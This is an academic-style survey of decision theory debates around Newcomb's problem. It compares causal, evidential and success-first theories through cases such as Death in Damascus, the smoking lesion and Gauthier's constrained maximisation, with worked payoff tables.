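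1. If an agent is stably in a position to know that one option has the highest actual value, the agent is rationally required to choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is stably in a position to know this about taking both boxes.
3. So the agent is rationally required to take both boxes.

The argument uses no formula for expected utility, and the button case is not a counterexample to it, because no agent there has stable access to the best option. A one-boxer has to deny that the objectively best act is the one with the highest actual value. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends one-boxing, suggested to Spencer and Wells a substitute that holds fixed only the facts about which the agent's choice provides no evidence. They answer that in the Frustrater case this would make the $40 envelope objectively best even when box A has $100 in it. This is strange because we imagine the agent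 taking box A while its contents stay the same and leaving with $100, but a convinced one-boxer may not grant that this is the comparison that matters. The argument improves on dominance because it isolates this point of dispute.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper popularized a case in which the act-only comparison undermines its own advice. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death has predicted where you will be and is waiting there. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* explains that if you notice yourself staying in Damascus, you know you would be safe if you fled to Aleppo, but if you notice yourself fleeing, you conclude that you will die in Aleppo only because you fled there.

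Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let *a* be your probability that Death is in Aleppo.

U(go to Aleppo) = 10(1 − *a*)

U(stay in Damascus) = 10*a*

If you lean towards Aleppo, *a* rises above one half and Damascus has the higher value, but if you then lean towards Damascus, *a* falls and Aleppo has the higher value. Imagining a miracle doesn't settle the choice either, because a miracle that diverted a traveller from either city to the other would probably save the traveller's life. The better city is always the one where the agent is not going to be, so a theory cannot recommend it to somebody who will follow the recommendation.

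Ahmed made the case harder for CDT in 2014 by adding a coin. For a small fee, such as $1, you can choose the city by tossing the coin, and Death cannot predict how it will land. About half of those who pay survive, while almost everyone who chooses a city directly dies. CDT nevertheless advises against paying. If paying the fee lowers your utility by *d*, tossing the coin is worth 5 − *d* whatever *a* is. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so one of them is always worth at least 5, which is more than the coin toss.

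Schwarz replies in a blog post that borrows Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*. He argues that the calculation stops too early, because a rational agent's probabilities change during deliberation. Leaning towards either city makes the other look better, so the agent should end up exactly undecided between them. Something other than reasoning must then break the tie, and it will look like chance to the agent. The outcome depends on whether Death can foresee how the tie breaks. Schwarz calculates the average payoffs for an agent who follows CDT into indecision and for one who follows EDT.

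| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's case is the third row. Schwarz adds that indecision is also unstable here, since an undecided agent expects to die and would rather do almost anything else. Paying for the coin is unstable too, because someone certain to toss it would do slightly better by going straight to Aleppo and keeping the fee. So CDT endorses no choice and no state of indecision. Schwarz finds this "a little awkward", and suggests that decision theory might give no verdict here or might need an extra rule for ranking unstable states. On his own measure, deciding to toss the coin ranks best among them.

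He also replaces the fee with a larger loss, so that you lose both your arms if you toss the coin. Anyone sure of tossing it would then have strong reason to go directly to a city instead, where the chance of surviving is still 50%. This weakens the intuition that paying is obviously right, but it does not provide a better option. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares draw a harsher conclusion from Ahmed's case. They argue that CDT's dependency hypotheses are systematically impoverished, and they offer FDT as the remedy.

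### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

In Death in Damascus, the agent is unlucky to face the choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where the agent could walk away at no cost, but CDT recommends a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not purchase. The buyer knows that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

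Whichever box the buyer purchases has only a 25% chance of containing the money. On average, it yields 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and the buyer loses 25 cents, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

For CDT, let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1, a purchase of box 2, and no purchase, respectively.

P(money in box 1) = *p*₀ + *p*₂

P(money in box 2) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

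These two probabilities sum to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. The buyer therefore values the contents of at least one box at $1.50 or more, and expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. An online reader objected that a sensible causal theorist would notice the figure of $0.75 and decline. Oesterheld answered in *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?* that $0.75 is the expected content of a box given that one takes it, whereas CDT uses the unconditional estimate.

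The example also shows how limited CDT's victory by definition is. Suppose someone is about to follow CDT's advice and buy box 1. A miracle that made them decline would save them 25 cents on average. A miracle that made them buy box 2 instead would turn the average loss into an average gain of at least $1.25, because box 2 is at least 75% likely to be full. So when only the act changes, the recommended option does worst of the three, and it was best only by the probabilities the buyer had before settling on it.

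Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier decision to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. A buyer who follows CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so the buyer pays the 20 cents. Refusing both offers would have cost nothing. Causal theorists can respond that CDT's recommendation also changes in Newcomb's problem after the predictor reads the agent, and with good reason, because the agent can then no longer influence what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday.

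The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict causal theorists well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can profit by replacing the $3 with any prize between $2 and about $2.22. People are at least that predictable in similar games. Over about 2.2 million rounds, one online rock-paper-scissors program had won 61% more rounds than it lost. An unpredictable coin would protect the buyer, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing one, and a seller who can observe the toss can empty the boxes in response.

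Another reply, from Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, is that a risk-averse causal theorist can take the Frustrater's envelope, since she may prefer a certain $40 to a gamble on $100. But Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer is risk-neutral. Solomon also concedes that risk aversion does not deal with every unstable case and that the right response to pure instability is an open problem.

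Some causal theorists would change the theory. One proposal, ratificationism, favours options that still look best to an agent who expects to choose them. In the sale there are none. Buying box 1 makes box 2 look better, buying box 2 makes box 1 look better, and declining makes both look full. Where there is such an option, insisting on it can be expensive. Spencer and Wells cite an example of Brian Skyrms's with three shells:

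| Predicted choice | Shell J | Shell K | Shell L |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

J is the only shell that still looks best to someone who expects to choose it, so a strict ratificationist settles for $1 when either of the other shells would probably have paid $9.

Spencer and Wells themselves limit CDT to agents with stable access to causal expected value. The buyer of a box lacks this access, so the limited theory neither recommends nor forbids the purchase. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a more definite repair. A buyer unsure what the seller predicted could consider several probability distributions and judge each purchase by the one least favourable to it. Under that distribution the box is probably empty, so the buyer declines. The same agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every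 distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but this repair does not require giving up the causal dominance principle, because buying a box does not dominate keeping the dollar.

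## Comparing how people who choose each way fare

Comparing people who actually choose each way doesn't require supposing a miracle. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get $979,000 more than two-boxers on average, and anyone who understands the problem can work this out before choosing.

Ignoring how other people have fared can look absurd. In Elga's (2019) one-act play *Newcomb University*, Professor Causey keeps pushing his finger into electrical outlets and getting shocked. Each outlet, he explains, scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks them if they touch it and shocks them slightly harder if they don't. If it predicts no touch, it doesn't shock them, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it after all. The outlet has made its prediction before Causey reaches for it, so he is better off touching it either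 way. Yet the freshmen who leave the outlets alone don't get shocked, and nobody has ever heard the melody.

In the play's second scene, an evidentialist professor prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good. Last week, a device gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that the professor would not fire today. When the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week, the professor puts her fingers in her ears. Elga regards the two scenes as the same decision problem described differently, so they are about equally embarrassing for both sides.

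Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers had taken to asking two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend the argument behind the taunt, which has roughly these steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box do better on average than people who take both.
2. Anyone facing the problem can see this beforehand.
3. If people who take one option foreseeably do better on average than people who take another, it is irrational to take the other.
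4. So it is irrational to take both boxes.

The first two premises follow from the description of the problem, and two-boxers usually grant them, but they deny the third. One-boxers accept some version of it, but Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that if "better on average" means a higher expected return given the act, the premise is EDT itself. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, where the best explanation of why one-boxers end up richer is that they choose rationally. Causal theorists then need a better explanation of why one-boxers end up richer.

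### Rewards for predicted irrationality

Gibbard and Harper showed that followers of EDT do as badly as followers of CDT in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Followers of either theory take both boxes, which the predictor foresees, so they get only $1,000, while people who would pass up the $1,000 get $1 million. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed, and looked for a case that would count against evidentialists in the same way. He decided there was none, because once an evidentialist is certain that a supposedly irrational choice will have been "richly pre-rewarded", EDT recommends that choice.

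Wells illustrates the causal theorist's explanation with a problem he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at the agent's eyes and puts the million in the opaque box if they are blue. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. One-boxers will be far richer, but only because of their eyes, and each of them has passed up $1,000. Wells then imagines that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. This property explains their wealth just as eye colour does in Bluecomb. Wells acknowledges in a footnote that the parallel is imperfect. Agents who know their own eye colour learn nothing from their choice about what is in the opaque box, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb.

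James Joyce replies that one-boxers were offered better options than two-boxers and didn't make the most of them. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing by taking only one. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the "opportunity defence" and argues that anyone who accepts the usual verdict on Frankfurt cases cannot use it. In these cases, a person acts unprompted while somebody stands ready to force the same act if the person wavers. The usual verdict is that this person had no opportunity to do otherwise.

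Noonan, in *Two-boxing is irrational*, argues against judging a choice by comparing its outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Someone who has decided to take both boxes expects to get $1,000, but must admit that they will almost certainly get a million if they take one. The only aim that two-boxing serves better is "getting more than I would if I were to one-box". Noonan holds that such an aim can justify an act only if it leads to an aim we can state without a counterfactual, and he finds none here. Two-boxers can reject this requirement, because not wasting money is an ordinary aim, and waste is hard to define without mentioning what one would otherwise have had.

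### The smoking lesion

The standard example of a misleading average is Stern's smoking lesion case, in which a gene (a brain lesion in some versions) causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Let smoking be worth 10 and cancer −1,000. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people carry the gene, and half of the carriers and 5% of the others get cancer, whether or not they smoke.

| Group | People | Cancer rate | Average utility |
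|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers who smoke | 160 | 50% | −490 |
| Carriers who don't | 40 | 50% | −500 |
| Non-carriers who smoke | 80 | 5% | −40 |
| Non-carriers who don't | 720 | 5% | −50 |
| All smokers | 240 | 35% | −340 |
| All non-smokers | 760 | 7.4% | −74 |

Smokers are worse off than non-smokers by 266 on average, even though smoking makes a person 10 better off whether or not they carry the gene. Smokers fare worse because two-thirds of them carry the gene, compared with about one in twenty non-smokers. Anyone who gave up smoking because non-smokers have the better average would lose a harmless pleasure and gain nothing.

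Evidentialists answer with the tickle defence, as they did about Joe's choice of career. Ellery Eells developed this defence in the early 1980s. Suppose the gene works by giving people a craving they can feel. All 200 carriers have the craving, and so do 100 of the others. Four in five people with the craving smoke, whether or not they carry the gene, and nobody else does. These assumptions give exactly the numbers in the table. But among the 300 people with the craving, 35% of both smokers and non-smokers get cancer. EDT therefore recommends smoking to anyone who has noticed the craving.

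This works only if people can detect whatever connects the gene to smoking. If the gene affected how they acted on a craving without their noticing, smoking would still be evidence of cancer and EDT would advise against it. Greene counts such medical cases among the main obstacles to judging acts by their average returns, and thinks the outcome depends on whether a sound version of the tickle defence exists.

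### Who counts as facing the same choice

The tickle defence restricts the comparison to people with the same evidence, and Ahmed treats the transparent boxes the same way. Someone looking at a million dollars and someone looking at an empty box have different evidence, so we can't use the first person's fortune to judge whether the second chose well. In the original problem everyone has the same evidence, and one-boxers do better.

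Schwarz objects in his blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* that this way of grouping people already assumes EDT. He would count two people as facing the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the opaque box. Grouped this way, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. Schwarz admits he has no neutral argument for his grouping, but thinks Ahmed has none either.

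Adam Bales traces the deadlock to a principle that both sides can accept: a comparison of winnings is fair only if the agents' circumstances are the same apart from their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. Comparing one-boxers with two-boxers is fair if making a difference means providing evidence, since the contents of the box may then differ, but unfair if it means causing, since the contents would then have to be the same. So the argument succeeds only for people who have already rejected CDT's account of making a difference. Bales finds the same fault in a popular argument for CDT, which starts from the truism that a rational agent cares about what difference a choice makes and then assumes the difference must be causal.

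A causal theorist might still want some connection between rationality and money. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops one through a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes, in a game where the predictor is right 90% of the time. Chloe first tries to equalise their opportunities by asking how Erica would do in the long run with the boxes Chloe can expect to face. This fails in a game with two doors, where the predictor puts $100 behind the door it thinks the player won't open. Whichever door Chloe tends to open, the other would have paid more. She also can't imagine Erica opening the other door over the same long run without supposing that the predictor is bad at predicting Erica.

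Chloe settles on measuring the wealth a choice creates, which is what it earns on average minus what the alternative would have earned with the same boxes. By this measure, two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000. A game with two envelopes shows a drawback of her measure. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise.

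| Choice | Average winnings | What the other envelope would have paid | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Chloe has to take X, so she wins half as much as Erica. Chloe accepts that people can be rewarded for irrationality and punished for rationality. This doesn't persuade Erica, because Chloe's measure doesn't count the larger sums usually available to people who choose as Erica does.

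### Betting on baseball

Some group averages favour CDT, which would be a problem for evidentialists if such averages could settle the matter. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes such a case. Mary bets on a long series of games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it.

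Mary follows EDT. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet is worth $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. So she always backs the Red Sox, and averages 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.70 a game. A causal theorist holds fixed the 90% chance that the Yankees will win, always backs them, and averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +$0.70. In 100 games their results would look like this:

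| Announcement | Backing the Red Sox | Backing the Yankees |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | 10 games, +$2 each | 90 games, +$1 each |
| "You will lose" | 90 games, −$1 each | 10 games, −$2 each |
| Average per game | −$0.70 | +$0.70 |

Ahmed and Price reply that the example is subtly incoherent, and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. Someone who has just heard "you will win" belongs in the first row of the table, where backing the Red Sox pays more. Backing the Yankees does better only when the rows are combined, and Mary knows which row she is in when she bets. Wells, who doesn't favor EDT either, agrees that the argument fails. Mary expects Red Sox bets to do worse only before the announcement, when EDT doesn't yet recommend them. By the time EDT recommends them, she expects them to do better.

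A two-boxer can say much the same about Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, and one-boxing comes out ahead only when the two cases are combined. The evidentialist answers that Mary has heard the announcement, whereas nobody in Newcomb's problem has seen inside the box. This difference is real, but it matters only if we should compare people who have the same evidence, which the causal theorist disputes.

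CDT's profit is also less certain than it looks, because Arntzenius assumes that his causal theorist has no beliefs about which bet he will place. Wells shows that without this assumption, a causal theorist who hears that he will lose and expects to back the Yankees will infer that the Yankees are going to lose, and so will prefer the Red Sox. If he then expects to back the Red Sox, he will prefer the Yankees, as in Death in Damascus.

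### Did both have the same opportunities?

Wells tried to build a case without this weakness, in which everyone has equal opportunities and EDT still does worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for it, which is worth −$2,000 on average. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box and sets a light accordingly.

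| Contents | Forecast: take it for free | Forecast: buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | Light on | On or off at random |
| Invoice | On or off at random | Light off |

The agent may look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and an evidentialist sees that the light is on. Buying the box would show that it contains the cheque, so the evidentialist would be certain to gain $3,000. Taking it for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice, and the expected gain would be about $2,667. If the light is off, buying the box has an expected loss of about $3,667, and taking it for free means a certain loss of $4,000. So the evidentialist will buy the box either way. Knowing this in advance, the evidentialist pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal theorist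 looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average.

Evidentialists would do just as well if they could bind themselves beforehand to take the box for free. Wells replies that causal theorists can't bind themselves either, and they still do better.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which EDT does worse. He extracts four problems from the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causal theorists in each. He also offers a case in which causal theorists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up poorer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, explains the central complaint, which is that the evidentialist and the causal theorist face different first choices. When they decide whether to look at the light, one expects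 to buy the box after looking and the other does not, so they have different evidence about what will happen later.

Weatherson sides with Wells. He argues that if different expectations about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, then the original argument is unfair too, since a committed two-boxer expects an empty box and a committed one-boxer expects a full one. An evidentialist could answer that those expectations concern the choice being assessed, whereas in Wells's case they concern a later one. That answer would save the original argument, but the evidentialist would need a reason to treat the two kinds of expectation differently.

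In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) describe a case in which no later decision matters. Captors will torture their prisoner, John, if a fair coin lands tails. First he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes, usually red for tails and green for heads, and he forgets each round afterwards. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red too. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that EDT tells him to pay, because a red light is weaker evidence of tails if he might have rigged it himself. Yet half of prisoners will be tortured whether they pay or not, and those who pay will also be poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT's verdict depends on a disputed view of how to weigh evidence when one may have lost memories.

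Weatherson's own example involves neither memory loss nor different beliefs at the moment when the theories disagree. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and calls "up" or "down". A demon who has not seen the coin, but has reliably predicted the player's plan, hears the call and guesses how the coin landed. If the call gives nothing away, the demon guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

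| Coin | Call | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone calls "up" on heads. On tails, EDT recommends "down" because the demon will have predicted the call, and a predicted "down" pays 44 while a predicted "up" averages 34. The evidentialist's calls therefore reveal how the coin landed, so the overall average is 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" on tails, because it is better than "down" by 12 if the demon predicted "up" and worse by only 4 if the demon predicted "down". The demon then learns nothing from the calls, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127. Other causal theories, including Arntzenius's, agree with EDT here, so the result favours Gallow's theory and not CDT in general.

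Gallow's player gets their whole advantage from heads, where both players make the same choice. On tails, that player does worse, getting 34 to the EDT player's 44. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, EDT would have the higher overall average, even though the decision on tails would be the same. Weatherson concludes that such averages measure which theory a person would have been best off adopting in the first place.

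## Changing the decision theory an agent uses

Which decision theory a person would have been best off adopting depends on all the consequences of holding it, including how others respond. If a predictor or a business partner can tell how you tend to choose, your way of choosing affects what they offer you before you choose. David Gauthier built an account of rational choice on this fact in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a book about why self-interested people should keep their promises.

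Suppose two people can agree to help each other, but each can later secretly break the agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3. If both break it, or they never agree, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that person gets 4 and the other gets 0. A person gets 1 more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. But Gauthier thought people are too translucent to hide their intentions reliably. In a community of trustworthy people who recognise one another as trustworthy, each gets 3. If they see through an untrustworthy newcomer with probability *t*, and refuse to deal when they do, the newcomer averages *t* × 1 + (1 − *t*) × 4 = 4 − 3*t*. That is less than 3 whenever *t* is above one third.

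Gauthier's "constrained maximisers" keep mutually beneficial agreements of this kind and otherwise maximise their own utility. Darwall (2022) separates Gauthier's claim that agents should accept this theory from his claim that it is the correct theory of rational conduct. The example supports only the first claim. The argument also extends beyond promises, because Gauthier's thesis about dispositions is logically independent of his views on fair cooperation, as McClennen (1988) points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor replaces the prospective partner, and a disposition to take one box replaces trustworthiness.

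### When a disposition is judged

Derek Parfit agreed that a disposition can be worth acquiring, but denied that it must then be rational to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and manages to do so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

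Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat, because the disposition had been a reasonable one to acquire. He later added that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made life go better. Parfit changes the story to meet this condition. In the new version, the disposition once saved the threat-ignorer's life, so acquiring it was worthwhile. A rescue party has also just landed, so giving up the coconut would soon lead to freedom. On Gauthier's revised view, it is still rational to refuse and die.

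Parfit suggests a third version, which approves of acting on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. This avoids the explosion, but Gauthier would have to give up his account of promises. Trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating an agreement. Once the other side has delivered and no new agreement is expected, someone who could break a promise secretly would be better off not being trustworthy.

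Which version we choose also matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose someone acquired a one-boxing disposition before the forecast and profited from it. Taking one box is rational on Gauthier's first two versions, but taking both is rational on the third, because the disposition has already brought its benefit and acting on it now would cost $1,000.

Greene finds this gap in a more general rule of Gauthier's, under which an agent should perform an act if, at some earlier time, following a plan that includes it maximises expected utility. Before the forecast, the best plan includes one-boxing, but afterwards the best plan is to take both boxes. Taken literally, the rule recommends both acts, and Gauthier never specified when to evaluate the plan.

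Gauthier kept revising his view. As Greene reports it, the rule he came to favour is that an agent should follow a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than never having committed to it. This differs from considering only what each action would affect from now on, which Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, calls natural to assume of an agent who wants life to go as well as possible. Under this rule, someone who planned to one-box before the forecast should do so, because they get about a million dollars instead of $1,000. Someone whose threat has failed should not carry it out, because that would be worse than never having made it. A translucent agent who accepts the rule therefore cannot deter anybody with a threat that would hurt the agent to carry out, and Greene counts this against the rule.

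### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen tied the evaluation to the moment when the agent actually makes a resolution. A "resolute chooser" resolves to follow whichever plan they see is best, and later acts on that resolve even if another act has come to look better. If the agent hears about the predictor on Thursday, resolves to take one box, and still holds that resolution when the predictor makes its forecast on Friday, the agent will average $990,000.

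In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, however, the agent learns about the predictor only when offered the boxes. The agent has had no chance to resolve to take one box, so McClennen's theory recommends taking both, and a predictor who understands this will have left the opaque box empty. Resolute choosers then average $11,000, like followers of CDT. Any theory that requires an actual commitment has this weakness when agents learn of a prediction only after it is made. Christopher Meacham's theory doesn't require one, because it recommends what agents would have bound themselves to do.

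### Greene's experiment on theories

False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can keep people from their goals. Greene thinks it odd to add rationality to this list, and suggests that among decision makers with the same beliefs, abilities and luck, the most rational should be those who tend to do best. A theory chosen on this basis is a "success-first" theory.

The method draws partly on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied games in which two people must coordinate without talking. In one, each player names "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Matching on heads is no better than matching on tails, so the standard game-theoretic answer is to pick at random, which wins half the time. But most people say "heads". If 80% do, two of them will match 68% of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule players can find is a rational rule, whatever its rationalisation.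 Greene likewise wants to judge decision theories by their results rather than by deriving them from axioms.

This faces an immediate difficulty, because decision problems usually describe what an agent believes. Nozick's agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but the predictor might be a fraud, in which case one-boxers would not get rich. Greene's answer is an idealised experiment:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in enough detail, including beliefs about what causes what.
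2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that the agent's probabilities match the objective chances, and in which the agent has unlimited capacity to calculate.
3. Vary either the act or the decision theory, and work out the average result.

The averages follow from the description of the problem, so nobody needs to recruit subjects. Anyone who says that one-boxers tend to be richer has already done something like the second step. Greene thinks that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary in the third step, and that one can favour one-boxing using only causal notions, because giving agents a one-boxing theory before the forecast causes them to end up richer.

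### A million dollars in plain view

Greene's approach differs from EDT as well as CDT in the version where both boxes are transparent. Followers of either theory take the extra $1,000 even when they can see the million, so with a 99% accurate predictor they average $11,000. Followers of a theory that recommends taking one box whatever they see average $990,000. Those whose theory recommends leaving the $1,000 only when the million is visible average $990,010, because they collect the $1,000 when the predictor has made a mistake.

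The choice is still strange despite these averages. An agent who can see the million and leaves the $1,000 behind gives up money without causing any benefit. Greene notes that Arntzenius called people who choose this way "insane". Greene agrees that taking both boxes is $1,000 better if we are comparing acts. If we compare theories instead, we take into account that people disposed to take the extra $1,000 rarely find a million beside it.

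EDT's split verdict is awkward for a different reason. An evidentialist facing opaque boxes knows that she would consider two-boxing better if she saw the contents, whatever they were. Greene cites Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's principle that people should choose an option if they can infer that they would regard it as best given full information. EDT violates this principle in the standard problem, while CDT respects it, as does a theory that recommends one-boxing whether or not the agent can see the contents.

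### The smoking lesion

Agents who follow a success-first theory must also not give up harmless pleasures just because those pleasures are correlated with misfortune. Greene uses a version of the smoking lesion in which Susan believes that neither her act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. In the idealised experiment this belief is true, so the experimenter can change people's decision theories without changing how many have the lesion.

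With the figures used earlier, 14% of the whole population get cancer. Smoking is worth 10 and cancer −1,000.

Everyone follows a theory that recommends smoking: 10 − 0.14 × 1,000 = −130

Everyone follows a theory that recommends abstaining: −0.14 × 1,000 = −140

The theory that recommends smoking does better by 10, although people who already smoke average 266 less than those who don't. Greene therefore arrives at both one-boxing and smoking without relying on the tickle defence. The two problems differ in whether adopting the theory affects the thing correlated with the act. If adopting a theory did change who had the lesion, Greene would treat the case as another Newcomb problem.

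| What varies | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, holding fixed what it cannot cause | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| The act, holding fixed only what it is no evidence about | One box | Both boxes | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works |
| The decision theory | One box | One box | Smoke |

Varying the theory also gives an answer in Death in Damascus. If one city is more pleasant, the best theory recommends going there, because nearly all travellers die whichever city they choose, and those who go there have a better last day. In Ahmed's version with the coin, the best theory recommends paying the fee. Shifts in a traveller's probabilities during deliberation don't matter, because the experimenter compares the results of whole theories.

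### Good effects and correct advice

Parfit's objection to Gauthier applies to Greene too. In a case adapted from Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who has seen him take it, realises that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts does no good, since the robber was already convinced. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that burning them is rational merely because it results from a useful state of mind.

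A two-boxer can likewise describe one-boxing as a regrettable side effect of a profitable disposition. But the comparison is imperfect, because the robber responds to the man's insanity and doesn't care what the man burns, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the very act that Parfit's argument would treat as a side effect. In the common set-up of *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, the disposition that the predictor reads is a psychological state that causes the choice, so an agent can't count on both being forecast to one-box and taking both boxes. This explains why one-boxing and the reward go together, but it doesn't show that one-boxing helps to produce the reward.

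The same disagreement appears in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong discussion. The original post distinguishes desirable dispositions from rational actions. One reply is that actions arise only from dispositions. Parfit could accept this, since a bad act can arise from a disposition that was worth having.

Gauthier tried to show that his theory was true by appealing to the benefits of believing it. He assumed the standard self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for the agent. Believing Gauthier's theory would be better for us, so believing it is rational according to the standard theory, and Gauthier concluded that his theory was true. Parfit answers with an objection from Shelly Kagan. The two theories contradict each other, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it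 doesn't matter which beliefs are rational according to it.

Gauthier later stopped using the standard theory as a premise, but he still needed to infer that a belief is true from the fact that it is useful. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that acts are rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The reward would give people a reason to acquire the belief, but it wouldn't be evidence that the belief is true. Greene partly answers this objection by excluding problems that reward agents for holding a particular theory. This excludes Parfit's case, but someone who thinks rationality concerns acts can still accept every result of Greene's experiment and deny that the experiment measures rationality.

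*Disposition-Based Decision Theory* offers another way to argue from a decision theory's benefits to its correctness. It repairs Gauthier's theory and compares it with CDT, finding that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either. It then proposes choosing between them by how well each serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. This would make usefulness relevant because of what the concept is for, without Gauthier's inference from a belief being beneficial to its being true.

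### Enforcing a theory on everyone

Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who is choosing which decision theory to promote through education or regulation, and who wants the highest average utility. Sjölander scores a theory *d* by E(U(*d*)), the average utility that would result if everyone in the population were made to follow *d*. Quantities such as E(U | act), which EDT maximises, and E(U(act)), which CDT maximises, evaluate acts, so Sjölander thinks they cannot settle which theory is better.

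Sjölander adds a third competitor, personal decision theory (PDT). On Sjölander's definitions, EDT and CDT agents maximise averages for the population they belong to, while PDT agents maximise what they expect an act to yield for themselves in particular. Two assumptions make it possible to rank the three:

1. *Correct models.* Agents are right about the quantities their theory uses. EDT agents know the average utility of people who perform each act, CDT agents know the average utility that would result from making everyone perform it, and PDT agents know what it would yield for them individually.
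2. *No direct effect.* A theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. If the act stays the same, changing the theory makes no difference.

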